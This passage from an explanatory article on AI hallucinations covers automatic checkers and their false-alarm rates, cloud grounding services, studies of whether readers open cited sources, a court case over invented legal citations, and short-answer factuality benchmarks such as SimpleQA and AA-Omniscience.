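but sets the result to 1 if any claim scores zero or less. It flags answers at 0.5 or above, so the contradicted dose alone is enough to flag this draft. If the model had written 50 mg and that claim scored 0.93, the result would be 1 − (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.04)^(1/3) = 0.67, and the remark about food would still trigger the alarm. In an answer with nine well-supported claims, however, the same remark would give only 0.32 and pass. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims, so it would ignore some of a longer answer.

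After a check flags a draft, the system can show it with a warning, delete or correct the faulty claim, or withhold the whole answer.

### Kinds of checker

HallDetect uses an entailment model, a small neural network trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its 435 million parameters take less than 1 GB of graphics memory, so it can run on an ordinary gaming computer. Such a model can be less accurate when a claim depends on a calculation or on several sentences that are far apart.

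A judge model can read the whole source, follow a longer argument and explain its verdict. But it may accept the same false statements as the model that wrote the draft. It also tends to agree with an answer it can see, so Li and colleagues hid the answer from the Checker in MARCH.

Exact matching checks a draft against the source document without using a language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program checking an invoice total of €1,234.56. The total scores 0.30 for appearing in the document, 0.40 for appearing beside "Total Due:", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. If the drafting model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.30. But a number copied from the wrong line scores 0.60, and the method can't check a claim such as "the drug is safe in pregnancy", which contains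 no exact value to match.

Looser matching does not solve this. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding similarity on 300 real answers and found that a threshold catching 94.5% of the hallucinated ones also flagged 87.7% of the sound ones. A word-overlap check can even score hallucinated answers higher than faithful ones. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), the hallucinated answers in HaluEval, a widely used test set, tend to share more words with the source because a model wrote them to sound on topic.

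Another approach needs no source. The program asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Different wordings can mean the same thing, so it first groups the answers by meaning, usually by checking whether each entails the other. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose the model answers the dosing question ten times without any documents. If four answers say 50 mg, three say 75 mg and three say 100 mg, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09, which suggests guessing. If all ten say 50 mg, even in different words, the entropy is 0. But it is also 0 if all ten repeat the outdated 100 mg that the model learned in training. Huang points out that agreement among samples from one model is not independent evidence.

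An internal probe is a small program trained to detect hallucinations from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Developers of commercial models usually keep these numbers private, but a probe can instead use the numbers from a separate open model that reads the finished answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tested this with seven open models. The largest had about 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet their results were nearly the same. Probes trained on one kind of hallucination detected that kind better than probes trained on several, so a probe may miss errors unlike its training examples. A probe also doesn't give the reader a passage to check the answer against.

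| Checker | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | the source and a small trained model | claims that depend on calculation or distant sentences | many short runs, up to 310 for ten claims in HallDetect |
| Judge model | the source and a large model | false statements that also seem plausible to the judge | one long run, or one per claim |
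| Exact matching | a source with numbers or quotations to match | numbers copied from the wrong place, claims in free text | very little |
| Repeated sampling | permission to ask the model again | errors the model repeats every time | typically five to ten more answers, then a comparison |
| Internal probe | an open model and labelled examples | errors unlike the examples | one more run if a separate model reads the answer |

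### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false claims | 40 | 10 |
| 950 good claims | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are correct, because good claims are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers the false ones. If *p* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of good claims it wrongly flags, then

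share of alarms that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Better models make this problem worse. If only 1.5% of claims are false, as in the earlier example of 18-claim answers, the same checker raises 12 correct alarms and about 99 false ones. If false alarms are independent, 85% of answers with 18 correct claims would have at least one wrongly flagged (1 − 0.9^18).

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar pattern in real answers. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A 32-billion-parameter model checked 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a marked passage. It flagged 1,035 of these, but it also flagged 1,549 claims that nobody had marked, so only 40% of its flags were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary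 answers, because another program had already selected these answers as suspicious, which made false claims unusually common.

Changing the threshold for raising an alarm helped only a little. At the strictest threshold the researchers tried, the checker still raised 1,098 false alarms and missed 254 false claims.

### Results on RAGTruth and FaithBench

RAGTruth's test set has 2,700 answers, 900 each for answering questions, summarizing news and describing businesses from structured records. The answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, so recent studies using the set measure how well checkers catch older models' mistakes.

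Most of these studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the checker catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's question-answering responses in RAGTruth contained a hallucination, compared with 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. A checker that caught 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others for both models would have an F1 of 0.40 on GPT-4's answers and 0.84 on Llama's.

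*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on the question-answering part. Its figures imply that about 18% of the answers contained a hallucination. The first row, calculated from that share, shows the score a program would get by flagging every answer.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 18% | 100% | 0.31 |
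| Repeated sampling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 92% | 0.35 |
| Judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B trained on labelled answers | 64% | 70% | 0.67 |

Repeated sampling was barely better than flagging everything. However, older models had written the answers and Claude produced the new samples, so this did not quite test a model's consistency with itself.

Other studies report higher scores on different parts of RAGTruth. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama 2 to flag answers containing hallucinations across all three tasks, where 35% of answers contain one. The best of their five training runs reached an F1 of 0.80, and one run produced no usable checker. The best open-model probe scored 0.72. *TPA* (2025), which traces how much different parts of a model contribute to each word, reports 0.87 with Mistral-7B.

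Newer judges still disagree with RAGTruth's labels fairly often. In *TPA*, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the labels on 82% of 450 answers from Llama 2. Some of the disagreements may be due to mistakes by the human labellers. When Chen and colleagues built a test set, a single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so they combined several people's votes.

FaithBench is harder by design because it uses news articles whose summaries had caused existing checkers to disagree. Human annotators separated unwanted hallucinations from benign additions that are true but not in the article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports each judge model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on faithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached 84.0%, GPT-4o 79.5% and the small Llama-3.1-8B 60.8%.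 A majority vote among three or four judges reached at most 80.7%, below the best judge alone.

Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test HallDetect on either benchmark. On a set of news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the hallucinated ones, and 58% to 64% of its alarms were correct. HallDetect's entailment model, when given whole documents and summaries, caught only 52%, but 83% of its alarms were correct. On summaries of dialogue, at most 22% of HallDetect's alarms were correct. The researchers compared it only with other methods that run on consumer hardware and left out MiniCheck, the most similar existing checker.

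Checkers score much higher on tests with artificial errors. The trained Mistral model that scored 0.67 on RAGTruth scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose hallucinations GPT-3.5 wrote on request. Checkers also do worse on long sources. In Chen and colleagues' own test set, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, a length many real documents far exceed, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

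### Can a system guarantee zero hallucinations?

Răduță and colleagues work at FlowX.AI, which sells software for building AI agents. They accept that any language model can hallucinate, but argue that the system around it can stop a hallucination from reaching the user unnoticed. Their design has six layers, including approved sources, fixed workflows, automatic checks, abstention and monitoring. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a hallucination gets past all of them is the product of their individual miss rates.

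Two checkers that each miss 10 of the 50 false claims in the example above would together miss only 2 if their misses are independent, but still 10 if they miss the same claims. Acting whenever either checker raises an alarm also increases the number of false alarms, from 95 to about 180 if the false alarms are independent.

The paper tests only two kinds of check, both on RAGTruth rather than in the company's product. The first matches numbers and other details against the source. It had a precision of 41.5% and a recall of 84.2%, so it flagged about 1,120 of the 1,757 sound answers and missed about 150 of the 943 hallucinated ones. Its F1 was 0.556, compared with 0.52 for flagging every answer.

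The method scored 0.776 on structured records, where Răduță and colleagues call it a strong signal. Flagging every one of those answers would have scored about 0.78, because the published figures imply that about 64% of them contained a hallucination. Withholding the worst-scoring half of all answers raised the share free of hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly one in four of the answers users would see would still contain one.

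Judge models did better than matching. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini gave a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a sound one 84% to 85% of the time, compared with 64% for matching and 50% for guessing. This measure compares checkers without choosing a threshold. Răduță and colleagues report that averaging the two kinds of score was slightly worse than using the judge alone. They suggest a better way to combine them but have not tested it.

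The paper also describes a hypothetical insurance company whose hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%. According to the paper's limitations section, some hallucinations would still get through, so the title describes an aim and not a measured result.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Flagging an answer helps the user only if the system then handles it well. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of handling 916 RAGTruth answers that their trained Llama checker had flagged. For each claim that failed a second check, the first method deleted it, the second replaced it with the closest text from the source, and the third had a model rewrite it. The system rechecked each replacement and deleted the claim if none passed. Three judge models then checked the results for unsupported content.

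| Response | Text kept | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Llama | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Delete | 64% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

All three judges ranked deletion as the most effective, but their estimates of how much it helped varied widely. Before any repair, they also wrongly flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean, so the remaining percentages probably overstate how many errors survived.

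Deletion can remove good information along with bad. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year sentence. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Replacing a claim sometimes produced nonsense. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

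False alarms can also cause unnecessary edits. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean, although some of those edits may have removed errors the annotators missed. Nobody asked readers whether the repaired answers were more useful. A system can reduce its hallucination rate by deleting more text, but deleting the 75 mg from the pharmacist's answer would leave advice about when to take the drug without saying how much. It would be safer to withhold that answer or replace the claim with the label's own sentence.

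### Grounding checks from cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell developers ready-made checks. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's version, which scores each answer on how well the source supports it and how relevant it is to the question. If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the check blocks any answer that scores lower on either. The default version penalizes anything the source does not state, even a reasonable inference. A newer version allows reasoning and conversational phrasing. The service accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text and 5,000 characters of answer.

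Google Cloud's grounding check treats each sentence as one claim, according to *Check grounding with RAG*. "The maximum is 50 mg a day, taken with food" would therefore get a single verdict, although the label supports only half of it. The overall score reflects the share of claims that the supplied facts support. An answer with nine supported claims and one wrong dose could score well, so a developer who relies on the overall score may miss the most important error.

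Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that only labels text as grounded or ungrounded and a slower one that explains its verdicts. The service works best in English. It can also correct ungrounded text, a feature that has been in preview since Microsoft announced it in September 2024. In one of Microsoft's examples, the draft gives an interest rate of 5%, and the source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the draft to "The interest rate is 4.5%", dropping the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction has replaced a true statement with an outdated one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources current, and The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports the company's caveat that the feature does not guarantee accuracy.

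None of these pages gives an error rate, and there seem to be no published independent tests of the three services. A developer therefore has to measure missed errors and false alarms on the system's own answers. AWS recommends such a test whenever a customer switches between the two versions of its service, because they can score the same answer differently.

Google designed its check to take less than half a second. Few timings have been published for other methods. Oukelmoun and colleagues give none for HallDetect, so it is unclear whether its small model is faster in practice than one call to a large judge. Checking a whole answer also conflicts with the way chatbots display text as they write it, so the operator can either make users wait for the verdict or let them read unchecked text. AWS warns that its service may mark an answer shown word by word as irrelevant only after the user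 has received all of it.

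## Whether people check the answer

Most operators leave the final check to the person who asked the question or to a professional who signs the result. Suppose the model gives the pharmacist the outdated limit of 100 mg and cites the old drug label. To catch the error, the pharmacist has to suspect that the number might be wrong, then open the label, find the paragraph on kidney disease and look at the date. A pharmacist with a queue at the counter may not have time for this.

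### How often people open the sources

Many people now see AI answers without asking for them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Few readers open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

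Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) notes that Google highlighted at most three on a desktop page unless the user clicked to see more. Questions were more likely than other searches to produce a summary, which may explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%. Many searches need no checking, so the 1% figure does not measure how often people accepted something they should have questioned.

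People also rarely follow links from ChatGPT. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT were never recorded going from it to another site. These figures are an imperfect measure of how often people check answers, because many sessions involve no web search and so offer no source to open, and some people follow links to buy something or use an online tool.

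People say they check much more often than these records suggest. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The figure was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many people said they verified AI answers, especially on health or politics. News readers may be more careful than the average Google user, and some people probably overstate how often they check.

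People may not open an answer's sources even when their task is to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is small and tested systems from July 2025.

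### Citations and trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got unrelated citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

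Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation showed its web address, so some of these checks may not have involved reading the page. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, perhaps because doubt led them to check or because they didn't like what they found.

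*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly on public policy, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. The researchers randomly varied whether an answer had references and whether those references were valid. References raised trust on average, and invalid or invented ones raised it as much as valid ones.

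The two experiments disagree on whether bad citations reduce trust in an answer. This may be because a web address about an unrelated subject looks wrong at a glance, while an invented reference on the right subject does not. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on answers with references, but this did not make them trust invalid references less. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not about vaccines or health care.

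### Warnings and highlighted passages

Operators can try to direct readers' attention by marking doubtful text. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with low-confidence passages highlighted in orange. Other participants also saw high-confidence passages highlighted in green. Both designs lowered trust, and orange alone lowered it more. Participants also clicked less and spent less time on the highlighted answers, although such marks are meant to prompt a closer look.

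Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. But no participant saw only green highlights, so the orange passages could explain the fall in trust in both groups. The experiment measured trust but not whether people found errors. A useful warning would lower trust in wrong passages without lowering it in correct ones, and testing that requires answers with known mistakes.

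On average, reading a general explanation of AI search had no effect on participants' trust in the answers. The explanation was Google's own text, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of AI search and says that high-quality web results reduce hallucinations, so readers got reassurance as well as warnings. Participants who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

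### Who checks and who does not

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Some participants checked answers regardless of the question, and others never did. Their existing trust in chatbots affected this more than anything about the answer, so their checking didn't target errors well. Participants randomly assigned to a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those assigned to a neutral one. Participants earned only £0.10 per question, so they had little reason to spend several minutes on one. People may take more care over their own health or money.

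Participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is weak evidence for checking one chatbot with another, because participants chose their own sources and the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also planted the wrong answers, so a second chatbot was unlikely to repeat them. In ordinary use, two models may have learned the same outdated fact.

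Searching doesn't always correct a false belief either. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news became 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Professionals have stronger reasons to check, but some still don't. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026 describes one of many cases in which lawyers have filed invented citations. Flycatcher had sued Affable Avenue and other sellers in a federal court in New York for trademark infringement. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. The brief also attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them, so it had content failures as well as reference failures.

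Feldman testified that he did not have time to visit a law library, where he could have used the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. He said he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used the citation checker Paxton AI, and then put the brief through AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

He also claimed that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and accepted only that AI had hallucinated the cases, so his account is poor evidence of how well such tools work. Even if his whole account were true, she wrote, he would have broken the court's rules by citing cases he had not read.

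Feldman's errors continued after the court warned him. In August, he filed a proposed reply that cited a nonexistent decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page number he gave belonged to an unrelated criminal appeal, so looking up the citation would have exposed the mistake. Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost because of its lawyer's conduct, without a ruling on its arguments.

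Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, had found and reported the false citations. In October 2026, the court ordered Feldman to pay him $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The published amounts imply about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, including the time spent requesting the fees. If looking up a case takes two minutes, Feldman would have needed two hours to check whether all 60 existed.

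Having several reviewers does not help if each assumes that someone else has checked. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which an Illinois court imposed $60,000 in sanctions on a law firm and one of its partners in December 2025. The partner had used ChatGPT to draft text for a brief and knew that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required any lawyer who used AI to review the output meticulously.

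### When checking takes longer than it saves

Checking every claim can take longer than writing without a model. If a draft saves *S* minutes and contains *n* claims that each take *c* minutes to check, the net saving is

*S* − *n* × *c*.

Suppose a pharmacist who knows the subject well can write a reply to a doctor in 40 minutes, and a model's draft reduces this to 10. The draft contains 18 claims. Checking them all cancels the 30 minutes saved if each check takes more than 1 minute 40 seconds. With assumed checking times, the results depend heavily on how the draft cites its sources:

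| Citation | Minutes per check | Minutes for 18 claims | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact excerpt beside the claim | 0.5 | 9 | 21 minutes saved |
| Link to a document | 2 | 36 | 6 minutes lost |
| None, so the pharmacist has to search | 5 | 90 | 60 minutes lost |

The calculation is more favourable for someone who would otherwise have to research every claim. At five minutes each, that would take 90 minutes, whereas checking 18 good links takes 36. But when a link does not support its claim, the reader spends two minutes on it and then has to search anyway. If a share *q* of the links support their claims, the average time per claim is

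2 + 5 × (1 − *q*) minutes,

which is less than five minutes only if *q* is above 40%. At the rates that Onweller and colleagues found, 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini, checking would take about 3.2 and 5.1 minutes per claim, so a reader would do slightly better to ignore GPT-5 Mini's links and search from the start. With exact excerpts that take half a minute to read, citations save time if more than 10% hold up. In practice, a bad link may take longer to check than a good one, because the reader has to go through the whole page to be sure that a fact is missing.

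Experiments confirm that AI can save time, but the savings may partly come from checking less. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. When the model was right, these people were about as accurate as those using traditional search. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages. Their accuracy was similar overall, but lower when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

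Better models also make checking less rewarding. If 1.5% of claims are wrong, a reader has to check 67 on average to find one error, which takes more than two hours at two minutes per claim. Someone who has opened dozens of sources without finding a mistake may reasonably stop.

An automatic checker can reduce the work by flagging claims for a person to check. The hypothetical checker described earlier would flag about two of the 18 claims in each draft. Checking those two takes four minutes, so the pharmacist keeps 26 of the 30 minutes saved. If errors are independent and the pharmacist corrects every one the checker flags, the share of drafts with an error falls from 24% to about 5%. But most flags would still be false alarms, and a pharmacist who started ignoring them would lose that benefit. The dose is worth the two minutes it takes to check even if it isn't flagged, because a mistake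 there could injure the patient.

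## Benchmarks that ask short factual questions

Because readers check so few answers, an operator choosing a model needs to know beforehand how often each one is wrong. The simplest way to measure this is a benchmark of short questions with known answers. The model answers without looking anything up, and researchers compare each response with an answer key. These tests are cheap to run, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and whether their key is right.

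### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest explained what a mirror is. Larger models generally did worse, perhaps because they were better at reproducing what people write. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. However, "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the older tests on which modern models score too high to be told apart.

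OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. A paid trainer wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change, and linked to a page supporting that answer. The trainer looked at four responses from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers disagreed.

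A model that scores 40% on SimpleQA may correctly answer far more than 40% of the factual questions people ask, because the trainers looked for questions that models got wrong. The benchmark's rules also exclude the pharmacist's question about the current dose limit, since the answer can change.

A judge model compares each response with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. They summarize the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. This simplifies to

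F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions).

The formula rewards some guesses. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, attempting one more question adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score whenever *p* is above F/2, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

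### Faulty answer keys and saturation

To estimate how many questions were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. The judge model marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers found that the judge had made a mistake in 15 cases and the trainer in 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, which puts its error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on others. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

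An error rate of 3% mattered little in 2024, when the best model the researchers tested got 43% right without search, but it matters more when a model can search the web. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search, losing about 212 of the 4,326 points. Roughly 130 questions may be faulty, and if the model lost a point on every one, they would account for more than half of its apparent errors. The model may also have matched some wrong answers in the key by finding the same page the trainer used.

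Fan and colleagues consider SimpleQA largely saturated for models that can browse. When scores are this high, a difference of a point or two between models may come from errors in the answer key. SimpleQA can still be used to distinguish between models working without search, as Kalai and colleagues' experiment with repeated answers showed.

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, found further problems. Many questions repeated a pattern, including 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and a third of all answers were dates. The researchers reduced the set to 1,000 questions:

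| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that the leading models all got right | 1,000 |

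Most of the deleted questions had no error. But when the researchers compared sources for the 1,218 questions left after balancing, they removed 145, or 12%. This is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. Part of the reason may be that the earlier steps favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key looks difficult because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

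The new version also has looser rules for numerical answers. The original judge rejected 103 km as the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour because the key listed 105 km, while the new key accepts anything from 103 to 107 km. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

The average score of the 13 models hardly changed, because removing faulty questions made the benchmark easier while removing easy ones made it harder. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o's score fell partly because the researchers had favoured questions that it got wrong.

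The scores on SimpleQA Verified also show how little the F-score rewards caution. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right on 54% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 attempted 95% and Claude only 36%, so their F-scores were 52.3 and 28.3. With search tools, models scored close to 100% on this version too, and Haas and colleagues recommend it only for closed-book testing.

### How AA-Omniscience works

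Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure both a model's factual knowledge and whether it abstains when it lacks the answer. The first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

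OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative documents, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult enough.

During the test, a model has no documents or tools. The prompt states that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A model may guess more often in a product without this instruction.

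A Gemini model grades each response. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heat content of coal coke is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The grader marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty without giving a figure counts as not attempted.

Let *c* be the percentage of responses that are correct, *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* not attempted. The two main measures are

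net score = *c* − *i*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*) = *i* / (100 − *c*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have placed fourth with a score of 0. Larger models generally got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The order also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 led in health, so the overall ranking may not identify the best model for a pharmacist.

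Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English, that many sources come from English-speaking countries and that GPT-5's wording may favour related models. The grading instructions are also inconsistent. If the key is 100 million, an answer of 100.2 million is correct, but if the key is 28 million, an answer of 28.1 million is only partially correct.

### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

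In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The model was therefore wrong on 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions, which leaves 6% that it declined or answered partially. Its hallucination rate was

37 / (37 + 6) = 86%.

The 86% figure covers only the 43 questions in every 100 that GPT-5.5 did not get right, not all of its answers. On those questions, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

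The definition is easy to get wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes that model's 88% rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", but that share would be 100% for any model that made a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26. Its accuracy follows from these two figures, since *c* − 0.36 × (100 − *c*) = 26 gives a *c* of about 46. The table shows rounded results per 100 questions:

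| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers than Claude and 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about two-thirds of the benefit from a right one. Claude has the higher net score because that score weighs right and wrong answers equally.

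A model's hallucination rate can also be high because it knows more. In the first version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, was right on 16% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. On the newer version, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and had a net score of 46, so it was also wrong on 22%. Its hallucination rate was about 69%, because those errors are divided by the 32% of questions it didn't get right, compared with 84% for Haiku. The two versions contain different questions, but the rate is calculated the same way.

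Because of this, a model that knows more may not score higher on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the index. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, accuracy on it counts for 10% of the total, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, for 5%. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it had previously declined. If the index adds the two parts at these weights, the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31.

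### Standings and changes to the test

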